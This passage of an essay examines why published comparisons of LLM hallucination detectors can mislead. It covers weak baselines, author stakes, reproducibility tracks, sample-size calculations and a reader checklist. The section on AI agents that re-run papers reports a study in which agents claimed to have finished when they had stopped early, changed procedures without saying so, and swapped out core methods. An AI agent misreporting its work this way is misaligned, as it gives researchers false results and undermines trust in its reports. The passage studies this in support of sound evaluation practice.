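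Re-runs also can't show how common selective reporting is, because an advantage can shrink in the same way whether the cause was a weak baseline, a biased labelling rule or unreported failed variants. Large re-tests in other fields have the same limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning that re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements claimed. That study and similar results for recommender systems and metric learning make it likely that some reported gains in hallucination detection are also illusory, but they don't establish how common such gains are in this field or what causes them.

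### Running a rival's detector

Researchers who propose a new detector usually have to run the competing ones themselves, because they can rarely copy a comparable score from an earlier paper. Li and colleagues list the models and datasets on which the 17 entries in their benchmark were first tested. The most common dataset, TriviaQA, appears for only nine of them. Eight entries use hidden states, and of the 28 possible pairs among these, only EigenScore and HaloScope clearly share both a model (OPT-6.7B) and a dataset (the conversational dataset CoQA). Even those two papers may have used different prompts and labels.

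The person who sets up the baseline therefore often gains if it does badly, which can bias a comparison without any dishonesty. A researcher whose own detector scores 0.55 will look for a bug, but may accept the same score from a competing detector because they expected it. The untuned probe discussed earlier shows how much a baseline's settings can affect a comparison, since choosing a better penalty removed an apparent gain of up to 0.10. The authors found and reported that problem themselves, and the example doesn't show how often authors leave baselines poorly tuned.

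Schaeffer and colleagues give two examples from other areas. One is a paper on private training data that won an award at the 2022 ICML conference. Critics replied that its method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline and that a standard method outperformed it. The other is a training algorithm whose reported improvement over a widely used one depended on a badly tuned baseline. They chose these examples because something had gone wrong, so the examples show that peer review can miss weak baselines but not how often it does.

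### How much credit a re-test earns

The researcher who discovered the badly tuned training algorithm described it only on Twitter, explaining that the field would not value a publication about it. In another of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 per cent as many citations as the paper. That figure is hard to interpret because most follow-up work gets far fewer citations than a famous original. A fairer test would compare critiques with other follow-up papers of the same age and topic.

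Some critical work does get recognition. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning study won an award. They also acknowledge that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques is scarce and that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience. They have an interest in the argument because members of their own team wrote critiques in three of the five main cases they use to argue that conferences accept flawed work.

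Most teams that re-ran hallucination detectors also presented a method or measure of their own. This may be because checking alone earns little credit. But people who build detectors also have the most reason to run other people's detectors, so the pattern could have arisen without pressure from reviewers.

### Benchmarks by people with a stake in the result

Researchers' interest in the outcome is a reason to check a comparison more closely, but not to discard it. Results that go against that interest deserve more trust. For example, Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced DRIFT but found that SAPLMA, a competing method from 2023, matched it on HaluBench and that a simpler version of DRIFT did at least as well.

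The results that favour their own methods are less reliable. They mark a score as an artifact of the dataset if it is within 0.05 of the score of their text-similarity control, which was 0.98 on HaluEval. Both DRIFT, at 0.96, and its simpler version, at 0.95, fall within that range, but they marked only the simpler version and listed DRIFT's 0.96 as the best artifact-free result on that dataset. This is probably an oversight, because they write elsewhere that the artifact accounts for most of DRIFT's HaluEval score, and they also left some rivals unmarked on TruthfulQA. Still, a reader who looked only at the results table would overestimate DRIFT.

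For users without labels, they also recommend another of their methods, which learns from deliberately corrupted responses. They call it the only label-free method that exceeds chance on their freely generated data, citing its score of 0.57 on RAGTruth. But P(True), which also needs no labels, scored 0.55 there, and they state elsewhere that no method significantly exceeded chance on that dataset.

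#### HaloScope in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues introduced no detector in their benchmark, but two of the 15 authors, Sean Du and Sharon Li, appear to be the Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li who created the detector HaloScope with Chaowei Xiao. HaloScope ranked between 15th and last of the 17 entries on question answering, depending on which model produced the answers, so there is no sign of favouritism towards it.

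The low scores could understate HaloScope's performance, because the benchmark's version reads the final layer by default. It does use labels to choose other settings, such as how many dimensions to keep and where to put the threshold. Two of HaloScope's creators are on the benchmark team, which makes a gross mistake less likely if they checked this version, but it is unclear whether they did.

A poor result for a 2024 method also does little harm to its creators if they have moved on to newer ones. Du and Li apparently co-wrote a 2025 detector that steers hidden states, and Sharon Li co-wrote SpikeScore with three other members of the benchmark team. Li and colleagues cite both methods but tested neither. Leaving them out avoids the appearance of self-promotion, but it also means they did not have to pass the test that HaloScope failed. Researchers' stake in their own methods can therefore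 affect which detectors they include in a benchmark, even when the scoring is fair.

### Programmes that reward checking

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at the ICLR conference in 2018. In its early editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. According to NeurIPS, the most useful submissions tested particular claims in new settings and looked for where those claims stopped holding, rather than just labeling a paper "reproducible" or "not reproducible". Since 2023, the challenge has published its papers in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which gives certificates to reproducibility studies.

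MLRC became an official track of NeurIPS in 2026, after eight editions. Its papers have a place at the December conference in Sydney alongside those from the main track, but they remain part of TMLR's proceedings, not the conference's. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* presents this arrangement as an experiment. The track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications, because accepting only failures would also create a publication bias.

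The track is limited to re-tests of work published since 2025, which excludes many unresolved questions about hallucination detectors. SAPLMA and semantic entropy date from 2023, and EigenScore and HaloScope from 2024. A re-test that explained why semantic entropy beats perplexity in one re-run and loses in another could still be submitted to TMLR, but it would not fit this track unless it also examined newer work. The ICR Probe, from 2025, would probably qualify, and its low scores on familiar datasets make it a good candidate for re-testing.

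Smaller programmes may be better suited to checking detectors. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work internally, ran a reproducibility challenge in 2026. It invited participants to tune a paper's baselines more thoroughly, add random and trivial baselines, remove components to see which matter, and try new models and tasks. Tests of these kinds overturned several of the claims about probes described earlier, including the claimed benefits of selecting neurons and of DRIFT's subtraction between layers. The organisers welcomed negative results, and submissions closed on 31 July.

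Conferences in neighbouring fields also have reproducibility tracks. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, doesn't require a reproduction to succeed, but it does require authors to evaluate the process precisely. Mauro (2026) announced a similar call for RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. In the ReproNLP shared task, teams repeat published evaluations of language technology, especially those in which people rate texts. Many detector benchmarks take their labels from similar human judgments.

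NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist before publication, with questions about matters such as code, experimental settings and error bars. Authors can answer every question truthfully even if they ran a competing detector with poor default settings.

### The proposal for a refutations track

In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that major conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, beginning with a pilot. Its reviewers would assess challenges to earlier work, including cases where the numbers reproduce but the authors drew the wrong conclusion from them.

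Schaeffer and colleagues argue for checking papers after publication on practical grounds. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers have a few weeks to find problems that can take far longer to demonstrate. The largest conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to an accepted paper or make its authors withdraw it. Someone who noticed the suspicious identical baseline scores in the ReDeEP paper, for example, could post a public comment, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see such comments and that they carry little weight. Under their proposal, conferences would link an accepted critique to the paper it concerns, and the criticised authors would take part in the review.

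They answer three objections:

- **Critics can already publish in the main track.** Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism, and sometimes connected with its authors. They compare the proposal to the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference created because it thought its main track gave too little incentive for that work.
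- **The track could attract hostile or trivial submissions.** Their answer is to require rigorous and constructive criticism of a paper's central claims, and to reject complaints about minor details.
- **The critiques could be wrong.** This has happened. A team that disputed a defence against adversarial images later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose stricter review, possibly with several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers.

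The third objection is the most serious for hallucination detection because the re-runs themselves contain errors. Reviewers could catch many of these errors only if they had the scores for individual answers, and replies from the criticised authors might also help.

Another problem is that the proposed review criteria would favor re-runs that contradict earlier results. Schaeffer and colleagues would judge submissions partly by how much they change the field's understanding, and reward those that overturn important beliefs, so a careful re-run that confirmed a detector's advantage would do badly. The calculation at the start of this section would then apply in reverse, because the re-runs that happened to find the smallest advantages would be the easiest to publish. Readers of such a track would conclude that detectors fail more often than they do.

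The policy NeurIPS adopted for 2026 avoids this by accepting confirmations, but it is narrower than the proposal. Reproducibility must be the central focus of a submission, so a paper that only disputed an interpretation would be less likely to be accepted.

### AI agents that re-run papers

AI agents can write and run the code for a re-test, so checking a result takes much less work. The NeurIPS track accepts studies that use or evaluate such agents. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, by ICML 2026 Agent Repro, describes a public drive that ran from 15 July to 2 August. The organisers invited people to pick a paper from that conference and have a coding agent test its claims one by one. Participants published logbooks of their experiments, simplifications, failures and results, and an automated judge then checked the logbooks.

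The main risk is that an agent changes the experiment to get it to finish. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined 30 reproductions by agents across 12 areas of machine learning and found shortcuts or omissions in 17. Some runs had several faults:

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed to have finished | 16 | Tested one of three required configurations of an image generator |
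| Changed the procedure without reporting it | 6 | Trained a summarisation model from scratch after its pretrained weights failed to download |
| Replaced the core method | 5 | Looked up exact text matches when the text generator failed |
| Reversed the conclusion by running at a small scale | 4 | Simple models beat the method that should have won |
| Saved correct results under the wrong name | 2 | Stored a retrieval score where the checking software couldn't find it |

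Of the 17 faulty runs, 16 were incomplete and one had only other faults. The wrong file labels are a nuisance rather than a scientific failure. Unreported changes and replaced methods are rarer than incomplete runs but more dangerous, because they can produce plausible numbers from an experiment that never tested the original claim.

These rates are rough. Yu and colleagues are promoting their own auditing system, and its automated checks decided which runs counted as clean. The 30 runs also appear to come from that system, which is meant to prevent such faults. They report that it executed robustly in 28 of the 30 runs (93 per cent), but only 13 were clean, so an agent can finish without crashing and still produce an unreliable reproduction. Other agents or newer models could do better or worse.

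Small tests can misrank hallucination detectors. SAPLMA trailed perplexity in the small timing test by Li and colleagues but led it on the full datasets. An agent that cut the data to save time without saying so would wrongly conclude that perplexity was the better detector, even if its code ran without errors.

Tight budgets make such simplifications more tempting. The ICML drive offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied. Hussain and Kantarcioglu needed 18 to 24 hours on a server with eight GPUs to evaluate detectors on one 70-billion-parameter model. Asking participants to list their simplifications helps, but a judge given only the logbook would miss any change the agent did not record.

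The drive's organisers also welcomed several independent attempts at the same paper, which is practical because costs are low. Agreement between attempts is more convincing if they use different agents and models, because copies of one agent may take the same shortcut.

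## Standards for a credible comparison

Many of the failures described so far come from choices researchers make before they compute an AUROC, such as who writes the answers, who labels them and how much effort goes into the baselines. The steps below follow the order of those choices. Several published proposals cover some of the steps, but none covers all of them.

### Stating the claim

A testable claim that one detector beats another specifies the kind of error, the tasks, the answering models, the competing method and the smallest margin that would matter. "Our detector beats semantic entropy" is hard to refute because it leaves out where the advantage should hold. A team might instead claim that its probe beats the best simple baseline by at least 0.03 AUROC on short factual questions answered by three current open models.

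The claim should also name the benchmark features that Belikova and Rykov use to decide whether two scores are comparable, such as the unit judged and the metric. They also want papers to report what supervision a detector received, how its threshold was set, and how scores for words or claims were combined into a score for the response. Their definition of factual accuracy includes a date. An answer that names a country's president can be right when the test set is built and wrong a year later.

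Dubanowska and colleagues recommend claiming only narrow abilities, such as detecting whether a model knows a given person or place. They borrow this advice from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who told people building defences against adversarial inputs to restrict their scope instead of trying to cover every case. They also suggest starting from a rigorous mathematical definition of hallucination. Most studies don't seem to need one, since a clear annotation rule is enough to test, for example, whether a detector finds wrong dates.

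### How many questions a gain of 0.03 needs

Suppose the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.75 and the new detector is expected to reach 0.78. The team accepts a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of confirming the gain if it is real. The number of test questions it needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}\left(V_1+V_2-2r\sqrt{V_1V_2}\right)$$

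Here $\delta$ is the gain of 0.03, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The correlation between the errors of the two AUROCs is $r$. Each $V$ is the variance of one AUROC multiplied by the number of questions. For a large test in which a share $\pi$ of the answers are wrong, the Hanley–McNeil formula from the section on random variation gives

$$V = \frac{Q_1-A^2}{1-\pi}+\frac{Q_2-A^2}{\pi}$$

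If half the answers are wrong, $V$ is 0.236 for the baseline and 0.212 for the new detector. With a correlation of 0.7, the bracket comes to 0.135 and the fraction in front of it to 8,721, so the team needs about 1,180 questions. The total depends heavily on the correlation and on how often the model is wrong:

| Correlation | Half the answers wrong | One in five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,910 | 7,530 |
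| 0.5 | 1,960 | 3,770 |
| 0.7 | 1,180 | 2,260 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 760 |

A team can estimate the correlation from a pilot by resampling the questions many times and correlating the two AUROCs across the resamples. Gabriel and Wang's comparison of first-token confidence with semantic agreement implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would raise the 1,180 to about 1,570. Two probes on the same layer will probably correlate more strongly than a probe and perplexity do.

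If a team chooses its sample size so that a gain of 0.03 equals 1.96 standard errors, it will use about 580 questions and miss a real gain of that size half the time. Testing separate claims about four tasks takes about 1,670 questions per task if the team divides its 5 per cent false-positive rate among them. Confirming a gain of 0.01 takes roughly nine times as many questions as confirming a gain of 0.03.

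Few test sets are this large. Li and colleagues report test sizes for seven of their datasets, and only TriviaQA (1,964) and HaluEval's questions (1,966) exceed 1,180. RAGTruth has 150 test responses per task for each model.

### Registering the plan

Once the claim and the number of questions are fixed, the team can post a dated public record of them, along with the main metric, the baselines, the treatment of refusals and the direction of each score. Readers can then tell a planned test from a pattern noticed afterwards.

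Mittal and Mittal are among the few to have tried registering predictions. Their prediction about word overlap was likely to hold because the intervals were wide, and a registered prediction is more informative if the planned test has a good chance of refuting it. Their other prediction, about a change of labelling rule, is untested because they left the test for a later version. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but they name no registry, so readers can't check the prediction's wording or date.

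### Answers and labels

The answering models should write the test answers, from prompts that contain neither the reference answer nor an invented wrong one. This removes the differences in authorship that make HaluEval's constructed wrong answers easy to tell from the correct ones. The team should use several current models and store every answer, sample and token probability.

A judge model can label all the answers, but people should check a random sample without seeing any detector's score. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to disclose fully how many annotators took part, how expert they were and how often they disagreed. Li and colleagues describe their judge's prompt in detail but report no human check of its labels.

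If a judge is wrong on 5 per cent of answers, a random sample of 200 answers will usually estimate its error rate to within about 3 percentage points. But the sample will contain only about ten errors, too few to show whether they favour one detector. The team could have people check extra answers on which the two detectors disagree most, because those labels have the most influence on the comparison. It would then have to give these answers less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

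### Baselines and tuning

Five simple baselines cover most of the shortcuts and weak comparisons described earlier:

| Baseline | Likely explanation if the new detector only ties with it |
|---|---|
| Task name alone | The tasks have different error rates |
| Answer length | The prompt or labelling rule links length to error |
| Classifier that reads only the answer's words | The wording gives away the label |
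| Perplexity | Extra samples or hidden states add little |
| Linear probe on hidden states | The more elaborate design adds little |

A tie between a detector and a word classifier doesn't prove that they use the same information, but it means a paper needs further evidence for its explanation of the detector's results. The word classifier, like the detector, must work without the reference answer.

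Each method should be allowed the same number of tuning configurations on the same validation data. Perplexity has almost nothing to tune, while a probe's layer and penalty both have to be chosen. In the study by Dubanowska and colleagues, a linear probe scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's questions at its best layer, but only 0.57 with the layer and settings that worked best on the three tasks together. If only one method has its layer chosen separately for each task, that choice alone could produce a large reported advantage.

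The team should then test the tuned detectors on a dataset that played no part in the tuning. Dubanowska and colleagues apply this rule also to detectors that need no training, because ReDeEP lost its advantage on Dolly when it used settings from RAGTruth. They also suggest logical checks. For example, "It is false that both A and B are true" means the same as "A is false or B is false", so a detector of false statements should score the two sentences alike. They further suggest checking whether a detector can point to the wrong part of an answer, which RAGTruth's labels make possible.

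### Analysis, cost and release

A comparison should report AUROC for each task as well as the pooled AUROC, because pooling can raise a detector's score for recognising the task. It should also give a confidence interval for the difference between two detectors on the same questions. For trained detectors, researchers should repeat the training with several seeds, use the same data split for both methods in each run, and report how much the difference varies.

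Reports of running times should state which steps were timed. Li and colleagues list 5.1 seconds per 100 answers for SAR and 435 seconds for length-normalised entropy, although both methods use the same five samples per question. The SAR figure evidently excludes the time to generate those samples. The same table avoids this problem by also counting extra model calls and tokens, which are 5 and 224 per question for both methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list 111 milliseconds per prompt for SAPLMA, excluding the time to extract the hidden states, but their estimate of about ten minutes for SelfCheckGPT includes ten new generations.

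Finally, the team should release the answers, labels and scores for each question. Mittal and Mittal publish the question, detector, score, label and seed for each item, which is enough to run a paired test. They don't list the answer text, which others would need to correct the labels. Li and colleagues promise code and datasets in their abstract, but their detailed list of released assets covers code, templates and documentation, not stored answers, labels or scores.

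### How the published proposals differ

| Proposal | Main requirement | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Beat a naive rule and a linear probe, then test on another dataset | Biased labels |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Pass fixed thresholds, including a lead over a text-only control | Poorly tuned rivals |
| Li and colleagues | Run every detector on the same stored answers and signals | An error in what is stored |
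| Belikova and Rykov | State what the benchmark measures | A flaw in a well-described benchmark |
| Chen and colleagues | Use natural answers and human-checked test labels | Different error rates between tasks |
| Mittal and Mittal | Make predictions before the run | A prediction that is too easy to confirm |

Several of the six proposals recommend using answers that models wrote naturally, and two require a comparison with a trivial control. None recommends equal tuning budgets or a calculation of how many questions the test needs.

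The two groups disagree mainly about breadth. Li and colleagues cover 17 datasets but train and test each supervised detector on the same dataset, so their results show little about transfer. Dubanowska and colleagues want narrow claims and a change of dataset between training and testing. A study can combine the two approaches by making a narrow claim and testing it on several datasets within its scope.

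Hussain and Kantarcioglu have the most precise rule, but it doesn't work well. They count any AUROC above 0.85 as validated if the lower end of its interval is above 0.80 and it beats the text control by more than 0.05. Three results pass, all from their own methods, and one of them needs the answer text in the prompt. SAPLMA scored 0.91 on HaluBench, 0.14 above the control, but is missing from the table of checks.

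A result can also pass the thresholds even though the researchers reject it. One of their methods scored 1.00 on the medical dataset MedHallu, where the control scored 0.71. This lead of 0.29 should pass, but their table lists it as −0.291 and labels the result an artifact. The verdict is probably right, because the prompts contained the answers, but it doesn't follow from the thresholds.

Two of their other checks are weaker than they look. They shuffled the test labels 30 times and found an average AUROC close to 0.5. Shuffling labels gives an average of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores, so this check can't reveal a shortcut. Their interval for DRIFT on HaluBench, 0.889 to 0.938, is about as wide as 500 test answers would give, but they describe a test set of 100, which would give an interval more than twice as wide.

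A fixed floor also excludes some real progress. A detector that scores 0.75 on a task where every simple baseline scores 0.60 would be valuable, but it could never count as validated.

### Hidden test sets and shared tasks

In a shared task, the organisers choose the data and the metric. Each team runs its own system, so nobody has to set up a rival's detector, a problem that no checklist can fully solve. If the organisers keep the labels hidden until the end, teams can't tune on them.

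The largest recent example is Mu-SHROOM, in which teams marked the hallucinated parts of answers by 38 open models in 14 languages. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that 43 teams made 2,618 submissions over three weeks. At least three people annotated each answer. Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi were surprise languages with only test data, so teams couldn't tune on examples in them.

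A high rank in this task is still limited evidence for a detection method. Teams used different language models, search tools and training data, so a system may have won because it used a better model. For each question, the organisers picked one output that seemed to contain a hallucination or was otherwise worth annotating, so the scores are a poor measure of false alarms on ordinary answers. Agreement between annotators, measured as the overlap of the text they marked, ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. The English figure is low partly because more people annotated each English answer.

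The ranking used each team's highest score, and teams made about seven submissions per language on average. Taking the best of several submissions inflates the top scores, by up to about 1.35 standard deviations for seven equally good submissions. Limiting each team to one final submission would remove this advantage. Vázquez and colleagues have since published the data and raw annotations, so others can re-analyse the results, but later systems can also train on the same data.

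### Objections to a common standard

The most practical objection is cost. Small groups may not have the hardware or the annotators, and a standard that only large companies can meet would leave fewer people able to check those companies' claims. But Mittal and Mittal ran their whole audit in about six hours on one T4, a modest graphics processor, through Google's Colab service. Having two people each check 200 answers at two minutes per answer takes about 13 hours in total. A small group can save money by testing fewer models and tasks and making a narrower claim, but it shouldn't do so by using too few questions, or questions that the model almost always gets wrong, as happened in that audit.

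A fixed protocol could hinder new kinds of detector. By default, the pipeline of Li and colleagues stores hidden states from a set number of middle layers and from the last few tokens of each answer. These are not enough for a detector that uses the first tokens of a long answer, or for SpikeScore, which uses a whole follow-up conversation. The standard could fix only the answers and labels and let researchers collect any other evidence their detector needs, as long as they account for the computation this takes.

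Shared caches can also spread errors. If one team stores a wrong label or probability, every paper that uses the cache will inherit the error, and the papers will agree with one another because they share it. The suspicious scores for length-normalised entropy described earlier show how a missing signal can go unnoticed. A second team could guard against such errors by regenerating and relabelling part of the cache. If the scores for each answer are stored, correcting a label and recalculating every AUROC would take minutes.

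Benchmarks also become outdated as models improve. Chen and colleagues call the choice of current models a moving target, and their own benchmark, published in July 2026, uses answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model from 2024 that they say they can't name for legal reasons. Better models also make fewer mistakes on the same questions, which makes the test less precise. With a correlation of 0.7, confirming a gain of 0.03 takes about 1,180 questions when half the answers are wrong, 4,280 when a tenth are, and 8,340 when a twentieth are. Maintainers could add harder questions each year and collect answers from new models, but they would have to re-run the baselines each time because old scores would no longer be comparable.

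### A checklist for readers

The first three questions matter most, because no later analysis can make up for unsuitable answers, bad labels or too little data.

1. Did the tested models write the answers themselves, without the reference answer in the prompt?
2. Did people check a random sample of the labels, and how often did they disagree with them?
3. How many right and how many wrong answers did the test contain? With only 50 in the smaller group, a lead of less than about 0.05 could easily be chance.
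4. Does the lead hold within each task?
5. Do the baselines include answer length, perplexity and a linear probe, with as much tuning as the new detector?
6. Is there an interval for the difference between the detectors, and did the authors train with more than one seed?
7. Did the authors also test on a dataset that they hadn't used for tuning?
8. How many labels and extra model calls does the detector need?
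9. Can you download the answers, labels and scores?
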